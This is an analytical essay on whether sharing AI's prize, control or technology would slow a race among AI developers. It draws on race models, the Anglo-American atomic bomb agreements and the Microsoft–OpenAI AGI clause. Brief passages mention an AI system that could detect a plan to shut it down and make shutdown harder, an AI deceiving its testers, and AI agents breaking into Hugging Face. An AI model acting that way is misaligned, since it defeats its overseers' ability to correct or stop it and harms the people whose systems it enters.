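### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

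Gan concludes that a promised share of the prize will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before. Audits could still make companies take more care, so Gan also considers requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond by raising capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, which is all that remains. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4%.

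A promise by one laboratory to slow down would not achieve much either. If one of the three adopts the speed set by the common rule alone, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

The model can't show how well the auditors will do their work, and it leaves out the possibility that an audit will find a serious fault and stop a project. But the criticism of the accord doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, because developers have the same reasons to race under an agreement that changes neither the prize nor the speed limit.

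### Sharing technology or control

Developers could share access rights instead of income. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries about capability at once, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, and each one's research would advance the whole industry, so each would take into account all the danger its work added. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private. Immediate publication could end the race between them, but it would also give foreign rivals and criminals discoveries they would otherwise have to steal.

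Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest sharing decision rights, and one aim of their research agenda is "avoiding races by sharing control". They imagine two teams that each believe their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. A trusted third party helps the teams agree on who would probably win a race. The teams then merge, and the likely winner gets slightly more influence over the joint project.

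A committee would run the joint system, which would have to serve the committee's members well enough that none of them left to build a rival. Critch and Krueger suggest that the system might need to predict how the committee would respond if a member were thinking of leaving. But they also warn that a member who suspects the system is unsafe may hesitate to propose shutting it down if the system could find out and make shutdown harder. They therefore want research on how a system can model a committee's discussions and on how to keep those discussions private from it, though they admit that these aims conflict.

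Merging laboratories lowers the risk of catastrophe in the formal models. In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two cuts that risk from 75% to 53%. A single joint project would behave as if under the common rule, because it has no competitors and bears the whole industry's loss if something goes wrong. Splitting the entire prize leaves a 12% risk, and merging leaves 6%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the figures are about 10% and 4%.

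Sharing control therefore adds fairly little if sharing income works as well as calculated. The main advantage of sharing control is that it also helps when developers care about things other than income. But if the likely winner gets more influence, developers have the same incentive to hurry beforehand as they do when shares are bargained over.

### Power, newcomers and effort

Much of the fear of losing the race may have nothing to do with income. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that the first country with very powerful AI could dominate the world. Some analysts worry that such a system could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave the enemy without a nuclear deterrent. Others expect countermeasures to work. A government that takes the danger seriously will not feel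 safe just because its rival has promised it 40% of the revenue.

In the race with a lead of 0.2, suppose enmity is 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from lost income and 0.5 from fear of the rival's power. Sharing the income fully would lower enmity to 0.5 and the chance of disaster from 75% to 60%. If 0.6 came from income and 0.2 from power, the same agreement would reduce the chance of disaster to zero. In these models, then, the case for sharing income is stronger between two companies that mostly want money than between two states that fear each other. Tan's result has the same weakness, because Tan treats losing the race as a loss of sovereignty but divides the prize as if it were money.

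Newcomers could also have a strong incentive to qualify for a share. Suppose a company would have to spend $100 billion to catch up with three leading developers, and would then have a 5% chance of winning a prize worth $1 trillion. It stays out, because its expected winnings are only $50 billion. If the leaders agree to split the prize equally among all serious developers, the company can expect $250 billion and will enter.

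In the table of averages above, two teams with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities have a 67% chance of disaster. If a sharing agreement halves their enmity but draws in three more teams, the chance is still 67%. If no team knows any team's capabilities, the same changes raise the chance from 50% to 60%.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In the same model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. The founders of an agreement could fix its membership when they sign, but any later developer would then be outside the agreement and have a strong incentive to race.

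Finally, a developer that is sure of its share may do less to make the project safe. Suppose extra safety work costs $80 billion and raises the chance of earning $1 trillion by ten percentage points. A sole owner gains $100 billion on average, so it pays for the work. A developer that will keep only half gains $50 billion, which is less than the work costs, so it doesn't. The equal split that stops the developer from racing also makes it unwilling to pay for precautions worth more than they cost.

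None of the models described here tests this objection properly. In the model of a race between teams, precautions only slow a team down, and Gan's model holds safety spending fixed. A simple remedy in principle is for partners to share the cost of safety work in the same proportions as the income. In practice, they would have to agree on which work counts as safety, and each would be tempted to include research that also makes its AI more capable.

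### What would tell these accounts apart

If developers are racing for income, they should slow down after they agree to share it, and promising 40% should slow them far more than promising 5%. If they are racing for power, they should keep up their pace until they also share control or accept inspectors. The clearest test would be an agreement that shared income first and added decision rights a few years later, because observers could compare how much developers slowed after each step.

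Newcomers drawn in by a promised share would be easy to see, because investors would start funding developers with little chance of winning but a good chance of qualifying for a share, especially just before a deadline for joining. Weaker effort on safety would be harder to detect, because a project can slow down and still neglect safety. Auditors would need to know how much each partner spent on safety before and after the agreement, and whether partners with smaller shares cut their spending more.

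Some predictions can be tested without an agreement. In the race between teams that know each other's strength, a leader takes fewer precautions when the follower is close. Laboratories would therefore be expected to test new models for less time when a rival is about to release something similar. If testing times don't depend on how close the competition is, sharing the prize will probably not lengthen them. Gan's view of the accord implies that its signatories will keep spending as much of their computing power on capability research as before. Outsiders could check this if the companies published the figure.

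Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race either, because they do not change the prize. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the Hugging Face incident, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction because the delay was short and involved one company.

Developers may also calculate much less than these models assume. Bova and colleagues mention work by Han and colleagues in which firms learn from one another's behaviour and often ignore safety norms unless policy gives them a reason not to. If companies tend to copy whichever rival is doing best, a shared prize could still help, because it would leave a reckless winner less far ahead of a careful loser. But companies would have to see that happen before changing their behaviour, and the first large payment might come only after somebody had won.

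## Do early bargains hold once one partner is ahead? Britain, America and the atomic bomb

Once one side has won, it may no longer want to share the gains. A court can enforce a contract between two companies, but no court can make a great power hand over half of what it has. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails, even though both sides want it now, because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

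### Why two states can both want a bargain and not get one

The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known account of the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so there should nearly always be some division of the prize that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states claim the same land, worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each therefore expects 40 from a war, and both would be better off with any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon argued that governments that understand this may still fight because they bluff about their strength, because the prize is hard to divide, or because they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain later.

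Now suppose that the land yields 100 a year for ten years, and that one state is growing and from next year would win a war 80% of the time. An even split for all ten years gives each state 500, and a war today gives each 490, so both prefer the split. But next year the growing state could expect 710 from a war over the remaining nine years, compared with 450 from keeping to the even split. It will demand at least 710, which leaves the other state at most 190. Even if the growing state gives up all of this year's yield, the other state gets at most 290 in total, so it does better to attack now and expect 490.

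Neither state has made a mistake, and the growing one may be sincere in its promises. The immediate danger comes from the weaker side, which has to act before it is too late. In a race for AI, that could mean sabotaging the leader's data centres while its controls are still unfinished. Fearon added that the problem gets worse when the prize is a source of strength, like a mountain pass, because a state that gives up part of it will be weaker when the next demand comes. Advanced chips and trained models fit that description well.

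Forethought's two powers face the same difficulty. Suppose they agree to split the 10,000 units equally when each has an even chance of winning. If one power's chance later rises to 95%, it values the gamble at about 6,310 units and no longer wants its agreed 5,000. It can offer new terms, which its partner is badly placed to refuse. These terms could fail too, because the leader will want more if its lead grows, and once it has won it can keep everything. Forethought accepts that sanctions and a damaged reputation won't deter a power that can gain a decisive advantage by breaking its word.

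The threat of retaliation might make a winner keep its promise. Suppose one power has won, but there is some chance that its partner could still reduce it to 1 unit for breaking the promise. The table gives the smallest chance at which the winner would keep its promise.

| Share the winner promised | With logarithmic utility | With square-root utility | With linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 10% |
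| 50% | 7.5% | 30% | 50% |

A small promise is much easier to enforce than a large one, and a stronger partner that fears ruin will keep its promise even if retaliation is unlikely. But when one partner has a decisive advantage, the other usually can't retaliate at all. A lasting bargain would have to leave the weaker partner with a way to hurt the stronger one, or with something the stronger one needs.

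During the Second World War, the close allies Britain and the United States made several agreements about the atomic bomb while the lead passed from one to the other.

### Britain loses its lead

Britain was ahead in 1941, and the British government's MAUD report that year helped to push the Americans into serious work (Wellerstein 2012, *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*). That October Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even run them jointly. The British responded slowly because they thought they had more to give than to gain, according to Margaret Gowing's official history, *Britain and Atomic Energy 1939–1945* (1964). By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should seek a merger while it still had something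 to contribute.

He was already rather late, because the Americans moved from research to building factories in the second half of 1942. On 14 December James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leader of American wartime science, wrote to his colleague Vannevar Bush that the only reason to share military secrets with an ally was to win the present war. Britain had no plans to make bomb material during the war, so in Conant's view it had no need to know how.

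Much of Conant's wording reappears in the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which Bush's committee sent to the Vice President and the heads of the army the next day. The committee considered ending all exchange, sharing everything, or sharing only what the recipient could use at once. It thought ending all exchange would slow the project only slightly. Canada might hold back its heavy water, a material used in some reactors, but the Canadian plant would make only half a ton a month, and the Americans expected to make 2.5 tons a month by January 1944. The committee worried more about Canadian uranium. It recommended sharing only what each side could use at once, partly because it expected the British to object strongly to anything harsher.

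Commercial interests also mattered. American scientists had just shown that a reactor could sustain a chain reaction, and the committee thought that atomic power might change economic relations throughout the world. Bush and Conant suspected that Britain wanted a place in the project for post-war prestige and trade. Wallace Akers, who ran the British project, was on loan from the chemical company ICI, which added to their suspicion. The British had similar suspicions. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins told the British ambassador that some American officials would return to big business after the war and wanted to keep control of the commercial uses, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

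The exchange of atomic research between Britain and America largely broke down. On 16 February 1943, Churchill complained to Hopkins, Roosevelt's special assistant, that the American War Department was asking for British results while refusing to reveal its own (Churchill 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*). By 20 March he had sent Hopkins four messages on the subject (State Department, *List of papers*). Roosevelt agreed to resume the exchange, but it still had not resumed by August.

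The quarrel probably delayed the bomb very little. Bush's committee admitted that the physicist Hans von Halban and his group in Canada would have been useful, but it didn't think the project depended on them. Britain suffered more, because it had stopped planning its own full-scale plant and was relying on the Americans to build one. Conant's letter gave secrecy as the main reason for cutting Britain off and did not mention trade, so historians have to judge from other evidence how much commercial suspicion influenced the decision.

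### The Quebec Agreement

The American government was so far ahead that the project itself gave it little reason to sign an agreement with Britain. But the two countries were also planning the invasion of Europe together, and Churchill raised the bomb in the same meetings. On 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Atomic Archive reprints.

The agreement split decision rights fairly equally. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it on anyone else or give anyone else information about it. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Access to information was less equal. Scientists working on the same problem would share everything, but sharing information about the design and running of large plants would depend on "ad hoc arrangements" approved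 by the committee.

Britain gave up almost all its claim to income. Because the United States was paying for most of the production, Churchill agreed that Britain would receive only the postwar commercial benefits that the President considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". Britain stood to lose a lot if atomic power was about to become very profitable, but the bargain was a rather good one if it removed the Americans' main suspicion, and it seems to have helped. The exchange of information resumed, and British scientists went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the bomb was designed.

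The more loosely worded clause failed first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used its phrase about ad hoc arrangements to withhold engineering knowledge from the British. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Robert Norris wrote that nobody could have been better suited than Groves to limiting British participation. The British hardly saw Hanford, the site in Washington state where the Americans made plutonium, though they learned a good deal about plutonium at Los Alamos.

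Historians differ on how much British help mattered. Norris quotes a biography he wrote, which concludes that by then there was really no need for it. Wellerstein credits the British team with major contributions to making the bomb work. Both could be right if the Americans would have succeeded alone but somewhat later.

The agreement also let in Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British delegation, who gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. Wellerstein considers him the most important of the wartime atomic spies and concludes that Conant's fear about secrecy proved correct. But keeping the British out wouldn't have kept the secret, because the American physicist Theodore Hall was also passing information from Los Alamos. Most of the damage to security came from how many people had access, a risk the two governments would have faced however they divided the income.

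### The French patents

A French claim predated the Quebec Agreement. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues in Paris applied for patents on ways of releasing atomic energy, to benefit French public research. Two of them, Halban and Lew Kowarski, escaped to Britain in 1940 with almost the world's entire stock of heavy water. They later transferred their own rights to the British government, which accepted some obligations to France in return. In 1942 Bush's committee had doubted the value of patents filed by individuals outside the government projects.

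After the liberation of Paris, Halban wanted to go there to discuss the patents with Joliot-Curie. Sir John Anderson supported him, partly because he feared the French would make trouble if Britain ignored them. Halban went in November 1944 and told Joliot-Curie, by then a Communist, something about the work's progress. Groves was furious and regarded the visit as a breach of the promise not to inform third parties. Under American pressure, Halban lost his place in the Montreal laboratory, and he could not leave North America for a year. Early in 1945 Joliot-Curie hinted to Anderson that France might turn to the Soviet Union if its allies left it out.

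Halban's trip seems to have caused more alarm than the loss of information justified. He denied giving away any important secrets, and Fuchs gave the Soviet Union far more. The quarrel did little to delay the bomb, although it made Groves even less willing to trust the British with information. The trip shows how an early settlement can weaken security even when nobody has yet earned anything from it, because Britain was obliged to discuss the patents with France and could not do so without saying something about the project.

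### A promise that died with Roosevelt

In September 1944 the Americans were close to having a bomb, but Churchill got better terms than he had at Quebec. He and Roosevelt initialled a short aide-mémoire at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York state. It promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after the defeat of Japan, unless the two governments agreed to end it. On paper, this let Britain back into commercial work and gave it a veto over ending the partnership.

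Few of the people who would have to carry out the promise knew about it. Bush complained in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had discussed post-war relations with Churchill without consulting his American advisers. When Roosevelt mentioned commercial use, Bush and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's adviser, replied that they expected no important industry for perhaps ten years, according to *Bush's Memo of Conference*. They were about right. Britain opened Calder Hall, the first nuclear power station to supply electricity on an industrial scale, in 1956, thirteen years after the two governments had quarrelled partly over future income from atomic energy.

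In the note, Roosevelt and Churchill also rejected telling the world about the bomb in order to seek international control, as Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* records ("tube alloys" was the project's code name). But Bush and Conant, who had wanted to shut Britain out two years earlier, now recommended that many countries freely exchange scientific information, as the historian Turchetti describes. They had come to think that secrecy would not last, while Roosevelt and Churchill still planned to rely on it together.

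After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the officials responsible had no authenticated text of what he had promised, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photocopy. The American copy turned up years later among naval papers.

### What "full and effective cooperation" meant

The bargain came under strain after the war. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record the British ambassador's announcement in the autumn of 1945 that Britain would set up its own research establishment for all aspects of atomic energy. The United States had working factories and the only bombs, while Britain had several American promises, a half share in the joint purchasing of uranium, and the knowledge its scientists had brought home.

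In November President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed another promise, calling for "full and effective cooperation" among the three countries. The British took this to include the designs of atomic plants. Clement Attlee, the new prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help. Truman answered that the words covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him they meant anything else. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* gives the fullest American account of the exchange. Its author, Arneson, was the State Department's adviser on atomic energy and so hardly neutral, but he reports the British complaint fairly.

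The Americans had reasons besides keeping their lead. They worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. A new agreement might also have to be registered with the United Nations, and they feared that publishing it would damage the UN talks on international control. Both concerns were plausible, but they also suited the Americans, who were ahead. The talks in the Combined Policy Committee broke down in April 1946.

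That August the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, cut off most exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. Almost nobody in Congress knew of the Quebec Agreement when they voted. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if Congress had seen the agreement. Britain did not publish it until 1954 (UK Parliament, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*, 1943). A secret agreement is easy to break by accident because only the few officials who know about it can object.

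Accounts differ on whether the United States broke its word. The historian Andrew Brown writes that the influence of the Quebec Agreement did not survive the war. Arneson describes the agreement's sole object as making the bomb quickly while the war lasted, in which case it would naturally have lapsed afterwards. But the agreement mentions post-war benefits, and its rules on consent have no end date. According to a State Department memorandum, the British diplomat Roger Makins argued in 1947 that the Americans had been obliged to share information until Congress forbade it, and still had to share what they had learned before then. The text supports Makins's view better, but the promise of exchange was never precise enough to settle how much the Americans had to share.

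This quarrel delayed Britain considerably more than the one in 1943 had. British engineers had to work out for themselves much that the Americans already knew. The quarrel also began to cause trouble for the American programme, because Britain still had one thing the Americans wanted.

### Uranium brings the Americans back

In July 1946 the two countries agreed to split new supplies of uranium ore equally for the time being. Britain had no working reactors, so its ore piled up while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the Americans decided to reopen negotiations. Arneson lists five aims they had. Four concerned uranium, including getting the British stockpile and more of the ore from the Belgian Congo, and the other was to tidy up the wartime agreements.

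The result was the modus vivendi of January 1948, a working arrangement that the Combined Policy Committee recorded in its minutes. The United States received all the Congo's uranium production for two years, as well as 250 tons already on its way to Britain. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. According to the State Department's record of the arrangement, an American official told colleagues that "we stand to learn more than we give". The modus vivendi also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

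Britain therefore gave up both its veto and much of its uranium for limited access to information. It might have held out for more, but it depended on America for economic aid and protection, and uranium it couldn't yet use was a weaker asset than it looked. As with Fearon's mountain pass, the concession also weakened Britain's position in later bargaining, because it had less uranium left to offer.

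Both sides remained mistrustful. When a member of the American Atomic Energy Commission was alarmed to "discover" that Britain was working on plutonium and weapons, Bush replied in *British Plutonium Production* that he didn't think Britain had broken the January arrangement. United Press' *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* reported that negotiators drafted a much simpler bargain in December 1949, in which America would share its secrets and Britain and Canada would make no bombs. The report relied on unnamed diplomats, and some of its details are doubtful. For example, it stated that Britain had never used its right to half the ore, which is hard to reconcile with the 1946 split. Fuchs confessed a few weeks after the bargain was drafted, and the plan collapsed.

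In 1951 an MP complained in the Commons that Britain had handed America "a great national asset for the period of the war" (Hansard, 1951). Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress loosened the law, and the two countries resumed close cooperation. Britain got back much of what Roosevelt had promised after it had shown that it could manage without American help.

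### How far the comparison with AI goes

A leader in AI might be more tempted to break its promises than the United States was. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years and did not let America take most of the world's resources. America also wanted its ally Britain to stay strong. If promises were this fragile between allies with so little to gain from breaking them, promises between the United States and China look even weaker.

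But much of what went wrong in 1945 and 1946 was ordinary muddle. One signatory died, another lost an election, a document disappeared, and Congress legislated without knowing what the President had agreed. Clearer drafting and an open vote in Congress could have prevented some of this, but they would not have overcome Truman's refusal, which he maintained even after Attlee had explained the British reading to him at length. The case is good evidence that vague promises weaken when the balance of power shifts, but poorer evidence about whether a precise, public treaty would have weakened too.

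Money would also matter more in a deal over AI. Nobody sold atomic power during the war, so Churchill could renounce the commercial benefits without taking anything from a British company. AI companies already have customers and shareholders, who would resist a similar clause. The wartime partners also hurried because they both feared Germany, whereas two states making a deal over AI might mainly fear each other.

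Finally, the atomic scientists worried about accidents and theft, but they did not have to worry that a bomb would act against its operators or deceive the people testing it. Bush's committee mentioned a very slight chance that an accident in making plutonium would destroy all life over a large area, and it recommended that the government take on the contractors' risk. The case is therefore much better evidence of how a division affects secrecy and trust than of how it affects the careful testing of an AI system.

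### Growing in step

Forethought proposes several ways to enforce a bargain between two great powers. In one, both grow in proportion, watch each other, and retaliate against small breaches before either can commit a large one. This works only if each side can see the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both governments care enough about future cooperation. Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked roughly like this. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even limited defences, so that each side would stay vulnerable to the other.

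The Quebec Agreement did nearly the reverse. Britain and America agreed in its preamble that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful, so the Americans built them all. That was sensible in a war against Germany, but it left Britain with few ways to respond if the Americans later stopped sharing. Britain also could not tell how strong its partner was. Norris writes that a progress report Groves showed the British in 1943 astonished them. Britain and America misjudged each other badly even though they shared a committee and a laboratory, and hostile powers would probably do worse.

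The uranium split was the part of the partnership most like balanced growth, and it worked better than most of the promises. Britain could hold back ore a little at a time, and within sixteen months the Americans were ready to negotiate. Advanced chips, and the machines that make them, might play the same part in an AI agreement, as long as the weaker partner controlled supplies that the leader could not replace. Three days before the Quebec Agreement, Australia's representative in London, Bruce (1943), in *Bruce to Curtin*, had recognised the value of such supplies when he cabled home about Australian ore. But balanced growth means paying for two sets of data centres, and it keeps two rival projects running. Forethought also concedes that a power might build up the decisive technology in secret.

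### AI systems that bind their owners

Forethought's more novel idea is that each power could give AI systems the authority to carry out the deal even against that power's wishes. Such a system might punish the other side's breaches in proportion to their size, or it might be able to damage its own country's assets enough that the country would no longer gain from breaking the deal.

A device like this would have solved some of Britain's problems. It would have kept carrying out the agreement after Roosevelt died in April 1945 and American officials mislaid their copy of the aide-mémoire. It might also have kept sharing designs after Congress forbade this in August 1946. British officials would have been delighted, but many Americans would reasonably have objected that a dead president's secret promise was overruling an elected legislature.

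An AI system could not have enforced the terms as written, either. The Quebec Agreement left Britain's income to the President's judgement, so a President who gave Britain nothing could still have claimed to be keeping the agreement. In 1945 the two governments signed a four-word commitment that they interpreted differently. An AI system would have had to choose between Attlee's reading and Truman's, and the losing side would have said that the system was faulty. The parties would have to settle such questions before switching the system on, which might take so long that one of them pulled ahead.

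Relying on this device is also circular, because it works only if people can already build powerful AI that reliably does what they authorised, and can prove this to a suspicious rival. Forethought acknowledges that checking the other side's system is difficult. The leader is also probably best able to alter its own system without being noticed. The device is therefore a poor substitute for control, though it could be a useful addition once control exists.

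### An enforcer that both sides build

The two powers could instead jointly create a third party strong enough to punish either one, such as an impartial military force run by AI. Nobody has managed this with human soldiers, because whoever captured the force would win everything. Forethought hopes that AI systems designed by both sides could be easy to inspect and very hard to corrupt.

The Combined Policy Committee was a weak joint authority. It could settle disputes about the Quebec Agreement, but it met in Washington, had an American chairman and remained subject to the governments it was supposed to restrain. When they disagreed in 1946, the Canadian member sided with the Americans and the committee sent the dispute back to the governments. The joint agency that bought uranium lasted better, probably because it dealt in a material that both programmes needed. A body enforcing an AI agreement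 would similarly need to hold something before a dispute began, such as chips or some of the cryptographic keys that Bostrom suggests for data centres. A leader would be most willing to hand these over while it was still unsure of winning.

Forethought also suggests that the two powers could gradually merge some of their functions, as European states did, until each depended on the other. Britain's most durable gain came from the work that the wartime partners merged at Los Alamos. After the war, the British scientists went home knowing a great deal about how to build a bomb. Britain did not need a committee to secure this knowledge, and Congress could not take it back. Fuchs also returned to Britain, where he took a senior post in the new atomic research establishment and continued passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

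## Can a contract say when the capability has arrived? Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Britain and the United States left many questions open in their wartime agreements, and the Americans usually got to answer them because they had the factories. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Almost every long contract is incomplete, since nobody can foresee everything that might happen and specify what each party should then do. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, 1986) argues that the owner of an asset decides in the cases a contract leaves out, and may use the asset in any way the contract hasn't ruled out. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and John Moore, 1990) describes ownership as the power to keep other people from using the asset.

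This leftover power matters before any dispute, because people who expect to bargain from a weak position later will invest less now. Suppose a cloud company could spend $10 billion on data centres designed for one laboratory's models, and the two would then earn $16 billion together. They can't fix the terms in advance, because the models don't exist yet. If the laboratory alone controls the models, the cloud company will have nothing to fall back on once it has built the data centres. An even split would give it $8 billion, less than the data centres cost, so it doesn't build them.

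Now suppose the cloud company has a licence and could earn $12 billion from the models without the laboratory's help. The two then bargain only over the remaining $4 billion. The cloud company ends up with $14 billion and is willing to build, but the laboratory gets $2 billion instead of $8 billion and has less reason to improve its models. Grossman and Hart concluded that ownership should go to whichever party's investment matters more, even though the other will then invest too little.

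Microsoft and OpenAI had to write a contract about a technology that nobody had built. They included a trigger clause, a term that changes the parties' rights when a stated event occurs, and made the arrival of AGI that event.

### The terms of 2019

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this and later versions of the terms. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that selling early technology would pay for the work on AGI, and that OpenAI could refuse any license that went against its mission. AGI itself would stay outside the commercial deal.

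The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. People could disagree in good faith about whether a system meets this definition, because "most" could be measured by wages or by hours. If desk work accounted for 60% of wages but only 40% of working hours, a system that did all of it better than people would be AGI only by the wage measure. The definition also leaves open how much the system may cost to run and how much human help it may have.

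Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, so it could resolve the vagueness in its own favour. Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then have lost. Willison says Microsoft would have lost all its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, while GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, mentions only future models.

Once OpenAI could manage without Microsoft, it stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then sell its best models through any company it liked. While it still depended on Microsoft's money and computers, it was better off waiting. Microsoft wanted the declaration to come late or never. If it never came, Microsoft could keep selling a system that everyone else regarded as AGI. Even without declaring AGI, OpenAI could use the possibility as leverage in negotiations. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would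 declare AGI too soon.

The OpenAI board's power to declare AGI was also weaker than it looked. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft took only days to prepare a new subsidiary that could hire him and the staff who threatened to follow, and he was soon back in charge. A board that declared AGI against the wishes of its staff and main investor might have faced a similar revolt.

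### A cap on profits

Four months before the Microsoft deal, OpenAI had created a "capped-profit" company, controlled by its nonprofit, to raise billions from investors and still keep most of the gains for everyone. Investors and employees would receive profits up to a fixed limit, and the nonprofit would own the rest. OpenAI (2019) set the limit for its first investors at 100 times their investment. If a $10 million stake earned $3 billion, the company would pay $1 billion to the investor and $2 billion to the nonprofit.

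A hundredfold return over ten years requires growth of about 58% a year, so the cap would affect only an extraordinary success. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to emails GeekWire examined. OpenAI expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors. Its investors agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns, but OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

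Later investors negotiated their own limits. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was in "single digits now". Microsoft's terms fit this, since in early 2023 the company was aiming for a return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, roughly seven times its money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

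The $92 billion was a "target redemption amount", which seems to have served as Microsoft's cap. California Insider reports that it would rise with inflation and by another 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it. Before inflation, four increases of 20% would bring it to $191 billion, and ten to about $570 billion. If OpenAI took a long time to become profitable, there might be little left for the nonprofit.

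### AGI as a sum of money

In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly linked the two promises in an unpublished agreement. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. According to Willison, The Information reported this in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given investors.

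Adding up profits is easier than comparing a machine with all human workers, but profit is a poor measure of capability. A company could earn $100 billion over twenty years from office software, while a dangerous system might earn nothing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, made no money. The test also depended on what systems could earn, so OpenAI could have argued from a forecast, and Microsoft could have responded with a lower one.

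This version gave Microsoft some protection against an early declaration, because OpenAI would first have needed systems that could earn enough to pay its investors. Microsoft would still have preferred a late declaration or none, since it could keep selling the models after receiving its money. OpenAI had a reason to hurry, because if the threshold rose with Microsoft's cap by 20% a year, a delay would have made AGI harder to declare even if the systems kept improving. The clause was originally meant to keep AGI out of commercial hands, but in this form it mainly protected the investors' returns.

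### The bargain of October 2025

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would end the capped-profit structure. After pressure from state officials, it agreed in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still planned to remove the caps and convert investors' profit-sharing units into ordinary stock, according to The Information.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote in its meetings, but in 2019 it had obtained a veto over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed more than half of the money, and Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total. The veto covered the 2025 recapitalisation, which nobody in 2019 could have described. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent quickly, because a large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the recapitalisation by the end of the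 year.

Microsoft and OpenAI argued over what OpenAI was worth. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's bankers estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's estimated $353 billion. If Microsoft's capped claim had a roughly fixed value, a lower valuation would give it a larger share of the company. For example, a $60 billion claim would be 40% of a company worth $150 billion but only 17% of one worth $353 billion. They settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment reduced to about 27%, worth $135 billion at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation.

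The same deal changed the AGI clause. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even if they were AGI. OpenAI (2025) published these terms on 28 October. The table compares them with the terms that replaced them six months later.

| Right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
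|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | Absent from the published terms; OpenAI spoke of winding it down |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
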